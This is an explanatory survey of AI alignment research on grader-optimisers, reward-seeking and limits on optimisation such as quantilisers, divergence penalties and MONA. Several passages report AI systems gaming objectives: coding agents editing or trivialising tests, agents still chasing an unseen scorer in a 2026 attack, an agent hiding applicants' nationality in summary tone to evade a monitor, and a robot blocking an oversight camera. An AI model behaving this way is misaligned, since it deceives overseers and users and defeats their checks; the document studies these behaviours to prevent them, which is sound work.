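- A simple formula counts the diamond crystals in a model's prediction of the world in 100 years. The best plan might produce diamonds that exist only briefly around that date, or exploit a mistake in the model, or make something that meets the formula's definition without being diamond.
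- A network with a human-like concept of diamonds responds more strongly the more diamonds it expects. The best plan fills the future with whatever objects excite that concept most, and these need not be diamonds.
- A group of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years studying each plan before writing down a number. Somewhere among the possible plans is a sequence of actions that impairs their minds as they study it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number.

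Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that if he were doing the evaluation, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still did not feel safe, he would return an error instead of a number. Turner answered that this procedure also has to be right about every plan it might receive, and that the search will find a plan it gets wrong. An alarm that gives suspicious plans the lowest score has the same problem, because it is part of the evaluator.

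Turner and Baker think a moderately clever evaluator can't reliably supervise a cleverer actor that designs its plans specifically to get past the check. Many people hope such supervision could work because checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. These are personal estimates, but the failed defences of Go programs support them somewhat.

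Turner and Baker argue that simple goals lead to the same problem as complex ones. Their examples are petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing noughts and crosses. If a superintelligent actor searches real-world plans for the highest rating on any of these, they expect it to fool the evaluator. A problem caused by the complexity of human values should disappear when the goal is this simple, so they take this as a sign that the problem lies in the design.

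### Two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the alternative with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. They call the son evaluation-child if she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, and value-child if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother judges things. She has a crush on his gym teacher, and his mental model of her gives slightly higher scores to plans that keep him near the teacher, so he works a little less and hangs around the gym. Much later, when he is far more intelligent than she is, he discovers that a plan to draw strange symbols on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, gets a score of ten million from his model of her instead of the usual eight or nine, and he has no reason not to draw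 them.

Value-child could make the same discovery about his mother, but it wouldn't help him, because drawing symbols on a blackboard isn't hard work. On value-child's first day back at school in Turner's story, his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream about it during maths, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He compares a few options and picks one that leads to more work, without searching for the plan he would rate most highly.

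Value-child can still make mistakes. A supporter of Turner's argument suggested that he might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and die when a classmate operates on him. Turner agreed that this was possible, but he thinks value-child would want to know about the mistake beforehand, while evaluation-child deliberately searches for such errors. An agent that can think about its own thinking can also avoid lines of thought that seem likely to mislead it. According to Turner's follow-up essay, an AI that wants diamonds would study better ways to synthesise them, because it would predict that this leads to more diamonds than imagining a superintelligence that tricks it.

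### Limits of the argument

Turner and Baker's claim is about what an agent aims for when it makes a decision. It doesn't imply that developers should avoid scoring agents during training, which may produce an agent that aims for something other than a high score. It also doesn't apply to every agent that rates its options. If Turner thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only aim in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as the most fun.

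One reader pointed out that an evaluator could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. An argmax agent would then sit and chew as intended. Turner accepted this. An evaluator that whitelists known plans leaves nothing for the search to exploit, but its designers must already know the plan they want. His claim is about agents that are supposed to find good plans their designers could not have written down. He also expects little of this problem in an agent that chooses among a few simple actions, but he thinks the problem would return if each action could be, for example, three paragraphs of English.

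### Shah on where the good values come from

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a system that searches a huge space for the highest predicted rating will exploit errors in the prediction. But he objected to the conclusion that designers should build value-child instead, saying Turner had not shown that this was safer.

Any useful AI system will act on plans that some process has selected very strongly. In a grader-optimiser, that process is the search. When an agent considers only two or three plans, most of the selection happens earlier, in whatever process generated them, since they are certainly not random samples from all possible plans. Shah concluded that considering only a few plans does not by itself make an agent safer, and that one has to ask how the agent came up with them and what training rewarded.

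That training can go wrong too. The mother might produce a boy who values challenges, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. Someone training a diamond-making AI might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI once for producing them, and the AI might go on to make pictures. If the trainer instead rewarded the AI for thinking that it was about to make pretty, transparent rocks, it might cover the universe in clear quartz. Shah thinks perfect values are as unrealistic as a perfect evaluator. He also noted that an evaluator with errors can still be good enough, as long as the agent cannot find them.

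Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect in the way that an evaluator does. In a follow-up essay, he treats a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in some situations. A person who values sweets might have thousands of these, such as reaching for a sweet when one is in view. If some of them were deleted, or if the person had to be hungrier before another took effect, the person would still like sweets. One student may care slightly more about marks and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. By contrast, a grader-optimiser can be ruined by a single large overestimate anywhere among the possible plans.

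This answers the worry about small gaps in a value, but Shah's quartz-maker has no gap. It has a complete and robust desire for the wrong thing, and a capable agent will pursue that desire just as effectively. Turner does not deny this, and wrote that an agent with bad values would be deadly. Part of the argument is therefore about relative difficulty. At one point Turner summarised how hard he thought each of them considered the various steps:

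| Step | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent that wants high evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Give it an evaluator that leads to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent that acts on chosen values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choose values that lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

Both columns are Turner's guesses. Even in Shah's column, the evaluator is harder to get right than the values, so in this summary the two columns differ in degree.

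Turner and Shah also had trouble agreeing on which agents the argument covers. Turner sketched in code how an agent with values might plan: it starts with a plan to do nothing, generates possible changes, and keeps those that lead to more predicted diamonds. Shah said that this looked like an ordinary optimiser searching for a high output from its own diamond-predictor, and asked why it did not count as a grader-optimiser. Turner answered that the sketch rates plans by how many diamonds they lead to, whereas a grader-optimiser would rate them by how highly its diamond-predictor would rate them, and would generate its changes with that in mind. This distinction makes sense as an account of what the agent is trying to do, but the two programs would be nearly identical. If the generator of changes were powerful enough, Turner's agent would also end up with plans that the predictor overrates.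 So, as Shah argued, the safety of Turner's agent seems to depend mainly on how it generates plans.

### Byrnes on better evaluators

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. An evaluator might instead store a billion graded patterns and score a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns it resembles. Removing a few patterns would hardly matter, so an evaluator can be as tolerant of small flaws as Turner's collection of influences. It could also mark down plans that seemed underhand, whatever their expected results, and learn from its mistakes.

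Byrnes added that value-child appears free of conflict only because the story leaves out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and the AI has a slightly different concept of a diamond. The AI may think of a clever new way to make what it calls diamonds, which the programmer will see as exploiting an edge case. Value-child exploits the gap between the programmer's concept and his own, just as a grader-optimiser exploits the gap between the programmer's concept and the evaluator's.

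After further discussion, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added a note that he objects only to agents that mainly or solely optimise the evaluator's output, not to every agent that contains an evaluator. The note addresses Byrnes's first point better than his second, which resembles Shah's objection.

### Christiano and Dai on doing without search

Christiano's main reply was that, in practice, powerful systems will probably generate several plans and pick the best, because the technique is useful and either developers will build it in or the systems will learn it during training. He saw reasons to expect such systems to take power from people. Since nobody has a safe substitute for planning, he argued, someone has to find an objective that a planner can pursue without disempowering anyone. He thought that telling people not to build systems that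 search for high-scoring plans helps only if planning turns out to be ineffective or everyone can be persuaded to give it up.

Dai worried that competition would favour AIs that search as hard as they can. He expected a developer who built one to beat a developer with equal starting resources whose AI searched less. He also doubted that considering fewer plans protects people very well. People consider only a few at a time and still fall for scams, cults and destructive ideologies, some of which began with people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then come across as many dangerous ideas.

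Turner told Christiano that he wanted designers to drop one kind of planner, which forces them to solve a needlessly difficult problem, but did not want to abolish planning. He admitted that he had no method for getting the benefits of search without the risks. He replied to Dai that maximising over every plan is wasteful, because the agent spends effort finding plans that fool its evaluator and its designers spend more effort defending the evaluator against them. He thought an agent that used its limited thinking time sensibly would win. He attributed most scams and cults to deliberate manipulation by other people, though Dai's examples persuaded him that dangerous thoughts are somewhat more common than he had assumed.

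Turner is probably right that a sensible agent would not examine every plan, but this does not fully answer Dai. A developer under competitive pressure can give an agent more time, drafts and options, and each increase brings it closer to the search that Turner warns against. Quantilisers, which choose at random among fairly good actions, are one attempt to limit this. Turner and Baker doubted that anyone would know which distribution of actions to draw from or where to put the cut-off.

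### Does training produce agents that want reward?

Turner himself suggests making a diamond-loving AI by taking a pretrained model and rewarding it whenever it collects diamonds. This works only if the model comes to care about diamonds. If it comes to care about the reward instead, the designers have accidentally trained an evaluation-child. Turner had addressed this in an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

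The essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, if developers reward a robot for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would choose a button that delivers the reward but no pizza over a pizza that delivers no reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

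Turner's reason for doubting that training produces such agents lies in how the common algorithms use reward. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, changes a network's parameters θ after each action by the rule

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a|s) is the parameter change that raises this probability fastest, R is the reward that followed, and η sets the step size. Reward only scales the update. The rule doesn't require the network to predict R or have it as a goal. If the robot ate pizza because it had detected melted cheese, training strengthens whatever computation led from the cheese to the eating.

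*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to the essay, separates two claims in it. One is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The other is that designers should not treat a reward function as a statement of which outcomes are better, because it serves to shape the network. The reply accepts both as important but would state them more narrowly. Richard Ngo, who had earlier made a similar point, thought Turner stated it far too strongly and overestimated how many researchers were making the mistake.

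The prediction does not follow from the update rule, because a network can learn to pursue reward if doing so brought more reward in training. The essayist Gwern Branwen described an agent whose best choice occasionally switches without warning. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward on half of all pulls and the other never does, and the odds that they have recently been swapped are 1 to 20. An unrewarded pull is twice as likely on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure doubles the odds of a swap. The odds are 16 to 20 after four failures and 32 to 20 after five, so the best policy is to change levers after the fifth. REINFORCE does not represent levers or swaps, yet with enough training it can produce a network that behaves as if it were doing this calculation to maximise its reward. Branwen concluded that the learned algorithm targets reward even though the algorithm that trained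 it did not.

In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which improve a policy without planning over a model of the environment. Developers often train language models with PPO, so critics go too far when they say this leaves out both humans and language models, the cases people care about most. But they have a point, because a model trained this way can learn to search. A reasoning model may draft several approaches, predict how each would turn out, and drop the weaker ones before it answers, which is direct optimisation by an amortised system. Some search of this kind is hard to avoid on new kinds of problem, where there are no good examples to copy and no practice games to learn from. The update rule does not determine the criterion the model uses to compare its drafts, which could be whether the code works or whether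 the tests will pass.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner disputed that coding agents' cheating on tests is evidence that models seek reward. He regards most of what people have observed as specification gaming, in which a model that cut corners in training keeps cutting them. An agent that edits a test may have a habit of making tests pass. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating claims about AI systems from its training text. Turner also noted that the best-known experiment covered only tampering with the reward mechanism, and that there was no experimental evidence about agents that seek reward in other ways.

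A reader of that essay wondered whether anyone believes that AI systems will care about reward itself. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but hardly anyone wants to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes. The reader did recall that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied heavily on the idea.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks the focus on reward is too narrow. *Fitness-Seekers*, which Redwood published in January 2026, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several related motivations about as plausible. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task, while Mallen's broader category of fitness-seekers covers agents that want, in some sense, to do well in training and evaluations. By May, in Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he judged that current models' misalignment was still somewhat incoherent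 but increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. He considers fitness-seekers notably safer in many ways than schemers, which behave well in training so that they can pursue hidden aims later, but he thinks fitness-seekers could still contribute to people losing control.

*Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, November 2026) reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack because it raises their score. The July attack on Hugging Face fits this description, because many of the agents already had their flag and were still trying to satisfy a scorer they had never seen. A habit of making visible tests pass would not easily explain this, because there was no visible test. The attack is still not clear evidence of a desire for reward in Turner's sense, since the agents were under evaluation and wanted to pass. But they behaved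 more like evaluation-child than Turner's 2022 prediction would suggest, even if "reward" is the wrong word for what they wanted.

### Experiments that could separate the views

Ordinary performance cannot show which motive an agent has, because training rewards behaviour and several motives produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin shows whether the agent has that habit or likes coins. To distinguish a liking for coins from a desire for reward, researchers would also have to make the agent believe that collecting the coin no longer brings reward.

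| What the agent learned | Coin moved to the left | Coin on the right, but the agent believes only the left wall pays |
|---|---|---|
| To run right | Runs right | Runs right |
| To want coins | Runs left | Runs right |
| To want reward | Runs left | Runs left |

The second test needs an agent that can hold beliefs about its own grading, which the original agent could not do but language models can. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure reward-seeking, which it defines as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor during deployment. The method gives a model contrasting beliefs about the grader and compares its behaviour under each. If one version of a model believes its grader favours long reports and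 another believes it favours short ones, a difference in the length of their reports would suggest that both are tailoring their reports to the grader.

A difference might also be innocent, because a model that wants to help could treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what its users want and adjust its reports accordingly. The test is more informative when the user has clearly asked for a short report and the model believes the grader prefers long ones. Value-child would write the short report, while evaluation-child would write whichever he expected the grader to mark higher.

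## Limiting the optimiser: quantilisers, penalties and short horizons

Turner's answer to flawed evaluators was to build an agent that does not search for high ratings. Other researchers keep the search and the flawed objective but restrict how hard or how far the agent can search. An agent might choose at random among fairly good plans, pay a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, or learn from only one step at a time. Each restriction adds protection but reduces performance somewhat.

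### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser needs a score for each action and a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It sorts the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. When q is 1, the agent imitates the distribution. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best-scoring action in the distribution.

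Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Actions below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0. The actions above it have a total probability of q under D, so the quantiliser scales them up by 1/q to make their probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm that action a does and the score leaves out, and h(a) is never negative, then

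expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

A 10% quantiliser does at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the trusted distribution, and a 1% quantiliser at most 100 times as much. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one plan in 10,000, weighted by how often people would choose it, is a disaster that gets the highest score. A maximiser that finds this plan will always pick it. The table shows what quantilisers do if scores under the trusted distribution are standard normal.

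| Fraction q | Chance of picking the disaster | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 4.0 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk by ten but raises the score by less than the previous cut did, so a mild quantiliser gets a good part of the benefit with little of the risk. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how bad the disaster would be. A 1 percent chance may be fine for a bad investment but probably isn't for a stock market crash.

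Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can only choose from the n answers that the language model drew, so it gives any answer at most n times as often as a single draw would. Taylor proved that quantilising is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. If an agent picks some action t times as often as people do, all the unmeasured harm might lie in that action, so a designer who wants to limit the worst case has to limit t for every action. The agent then scores highest by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

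### Why a threshold is not enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan scoring above a set threshold. The disaster also scores above the threshold, so the rule allows the agent to choose it every time. MIRI discusses a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser's plans would easily score high enough. A quantiliser might also do this, but with at most 1/q times the probability that the trusted distribution assigns to it.

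A satisficer that draws at random from the trusted distribution until it finds a plan that scores above the threshold is a quantiliser, and q is the share of the distribution that scores above it. A designer who sets the threshold without knowing q doesn't know how strong the guarantee is. If one plan in a million qualifies, the agent may do a million times as much harm as the people it learned from.

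Another natural idea is to add a bonus for familiar actions to the score and take the action with the highest total. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent tends to settle on a single action. If people take that action once in a million times and the agent takes it every time, the guarantee is again a million times weaker. (A language model trained with a KL penalty avoids this particular problem, because it still spreads its choices over many answers.)

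### What the trusted distribution has to provide

The bound is a multiple of the harm in the trusted distribution, so it is useful only if that harm is small. Carey (2019) formalises this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* as the condition that demonstrations must adequately show anything the teacher leaves out of the score. Recordings of people include accidents and fraud as well as good work. In practice, developers would also have to train a model to imitate the recordings, and the bound would then be relative to the harm in the model's distribution. If the model gives some strange action a much higher probability than people do, the quantiliser starts from that inflated probability and may multiply it.

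Quantilising also gains little when good plans are rare. Suppose good plans make up a share g of the trusted distribution, and disasters that score at least as well make up a share d. To choose only among high-scoring plans, the agent needs q = g + d, and it then picks a disaster with probability d/(g + d). If d is 1 in 10,000 and g is 1 in 100, that probability is about 1 percent. If g is instead 1 in a million, it is 99 percent. A quantiliser is therefore useful when good plans are much more common than disastrous plans that fool the evaluator. That is plausible for routine work that people already do fairly well, but much less so for a task that nobody has managed, such as finding the first cure for a disease. Turner and Baker's argument about long plans suggests that the ratio of good plans to disastrous ones falls as plans become more ambitious.

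The bound also assumes that any effects the score leaves out are harmful. Suppose half of all human plans have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but if the harmful half scores better, a 50% quantiliser chooses only harmful plans. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the possible harm has a fixed limit, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than quantilising. *When to use quantilization* considers the unlimited case the right model for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions may have distant and complicated effects. It leaves open whether a quantiliser would suit some narrower but important tasks.

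### Repeated choices

Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, and people take each of them one time in ten. They would take all ten by chance once in 10 billion attempts. A 10% quantiliser that chooses afresh at each step can take all ten with certainty if each is the best-scoring option when it comes up. The limit on harm therefore rises from 10 times the human level to 10 billion times. Designers could keep the limit at 10 times by applying the quantiliser once to complete ten-step plans, but they would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

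Even a risk that does not compound in this way accumulates. An agent with a 1 percent chance of disaster at each decision has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to repeated choices by assuming that the costs are independent, and gives a reasonably fast algorithm to compute the policy. That assumption is hard to defend when a disaster builds up over several steps, like the one described earlier.

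### Quantilisers in three games

Carey tested quantilisers on altered versions of three simple games. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the true reward penalised. The quantilisers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games.

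Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three games and got lower true rewards than the quantilisers. On the hopping robot, a 1% quantiliser did much better than imitating all the recorded games, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. A likely reason for the weaker results is a shortage of data, since the best 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

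### Hacking relative to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a trusted policy to define reward hacking as well as to prevent it. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to match the true reward for the behaviour they have in mind. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for commuting time as long as cars drive roughly as humans would.

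Under their definition, a function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. The correlation requirement excludes functions that never resembled the true reward, and the comparison with the reference policy gives a definite standard for failure. Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition has no such reference point. The drawback is that the result depends on the reference policy. If that policy is a terrible driver, an agent that does slightly better is not hacking, even if it drives absurdly.

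The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, P the proxy reward that a new policy gains over the reference policy, and T the true reward that it gains, with each gain measured in standard deviations. Then

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of

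(new frequency / old frequency) − 1

over the situations and actions that the new policy encounters.

The proof uses the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, which is the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. Under the reference policy, this part has mean zero and standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So P − rT is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², which rearranges into the guarantee.

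If the correlation r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. A policy that gains 1.5 on the proxy with a χ² of 4 must gain at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4, in true reward. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 9, the bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8, which is negative, so the true reward might have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train agents to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker.

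### Why χ², and why visited states

In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, raising the frequency of some answers from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 1,000 gave a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. The same change gives a χ² divergence of about 10¹², so a χ² penalty would rule it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues also base the penalty on differences in the states that policies visit and the actions they take there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same situation, but policies with similar actions can end up in very different situations. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, one agent gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, yet the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states and actions detects this change, whereas a penalty on actions alone hardly does. Laidlaw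 and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee like the one above. For a chatbot that answers each prompt once, the two comparisons are the same.

Computing the exact divergence between the states visited by the new policy and those visited by the reference policy is impractical, so another network estimates it by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. This adds another learned component that could be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour.

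They tested the penalties in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues, though in the diabetes task the true reward is now the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money on insulin. In the fourth, a language model was trained with a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. In the last, a robot on a grid waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives median true rewards, and higher is better.

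| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
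| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty on visited states helped most in the diabetes task, where it achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it achieved only 11 percent, and a KL penalty on visited states did better, with a median of −10.24. The language model's lead of 0.13 is small compared with the variation between runs. The results support comparing visited states more strongly than they support replacing KL with χ².

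The table shows the best penalty strength for each method. A designer who cannot measure the true reward, or its correlation with the proxy, would have to guess this strength. The χ² penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, so a rough guess might be good enough. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does, so it does not apply to improvements that require entirely new behaviour.

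*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* addresses the case where designers have no high-performing reference policy. People compare runs of a mediocre reference policy with runs of the agent trained on the proxy reward. The method learns a correction from these comparisons, which mainly lowers the proxy reward where it was too high. It uses the reference policy to find errors in the objective, so the agent does not have to stay close to that policy.

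### Training against every plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train the agent for the worst case. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose lowest true reward across all of these functions is highest. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst function has an exact formula. In the notation above, the agent maximises

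rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The P² term makes the penalty smaller than before. The agent has to change its behaviour somewhat to score better on the proxy, and this formula does not penalise that unavoidable change. With r = 0.8, P = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain in true reward rises from 0.38 to 0.41, so the two guarantees can be close for a given policy. The constant r also sets how cautious the agent is, so a designer who distrusts the proxy can choose a low value.

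In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. The worst case is then a short list of weights that people can read to see which omissions would hurt most. In tests across several environments, both versions beat Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case reward, as one would expect of agents trained to maximise it. They also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the approach is useful.

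### When to stop

A simpler restriction is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner in their experiments with language models. It is difficult to choose when to stop without seeing the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem.

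Suppose a machine has ten hours to divide between two jobs. The proxy is the hours spent on job A, while the true value is the hours on A plus twice the hours on B. The machine starts with four hours on B and six idle.

| Hours on A (the proxy) | Hours on B | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the machine fills its idle hours with job A, and both rewards rise. Once none are left, it can only increase A by taking hours from B, and the true value falls. On a graph of hours spent on A and B, the machine moves parallel to the A axis until it reaches the ten-hour limit, then turns 45 degrees to follow it.

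The two rewards can also be drawn as directions on this graph. The proxy rises fastest along the A axis, and the true value rises fastest at about 63 degrees to it. A movement lowers the true value only if it is more than 90 degrees from the true value's direction. If the designers know that the two directions differ by at most θ, any movement within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction will not lower the true value. Here the limit is 27 degrees, so the machine should stop before making the 45-degree turn, when the true value is highest.

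The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, where a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, as in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. However, someone must supply θ. If θ is too low, the true reward can fall, and if it is too high, training stops while still helping. As with Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation, the designers need to know something about how good the proxy is before they can use it safely.

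### Optimising one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that distance from a trusted policy has no direct connection with how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Their method from Google DeepMind, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), limits how far ahead training can reward an agent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on

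immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made before seeing the results, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

The benefit is clearest for hacks that need two or more steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. In one experiment in the paper, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that earns reward for passing them. A second language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they cover the problem. On one problem, which asks whether a triangle has two equal sides, the first model could write ten correct tests whose answer is always "true", then a program that always returns "true".

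Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get a quality score of 0.9, and the agent's program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. In the experiment, test quality has a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

| Tests | Reward that trains test-writing, ordinary method | Reward that trains test-writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.09 |
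| Easy | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 | 0.09 |

The ordinary method gives the agent a strong reason to write easy tests. MONA removes that reason, even if the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are too easy, because the program's later score does not affect the test-writing step. However, easy tests might also be easier to get right, and if they scored 1.0 for quality, MONA would favour them too.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to write overly simple tests, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on the separate ones. These results are averages over ten training runs per method. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now obsolete, and its prompt told it to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works but gives little idea of its effect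 on a current coding agent.

### Loans, cameras and approval that looks at results

In a second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its monitor flagged almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible for an agent that doesn't use nationality.

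Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, and the first agent still hid the information, so the monitor doesn't seem to have taught it to do so. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The later reward for good decisions seems to have been enough to produce the code.

A third experiment used a small grid world in which a robot was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so a robot that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Robots trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, but a robot trained one step at a time did not. When the overseer's approval was noisy, the short-sighted robot sometimes failed at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon worked well without hacking, though finding it in a real task would require recognising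 the hack.

Ordinary training did produce a hack in these cases. In a fourth environment, an auction, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to make two agents collude, but it did not, so they could not test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

The approval has to come from a prediction, not from the later result. In a variant of the loan experiment, researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the decision-maker act on each summary and scoring the result. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. Designers may find such approval attractive because it is more accurate than an overseer's guess, but it also rewards whatever raises the later score.

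### What MONA leaves open

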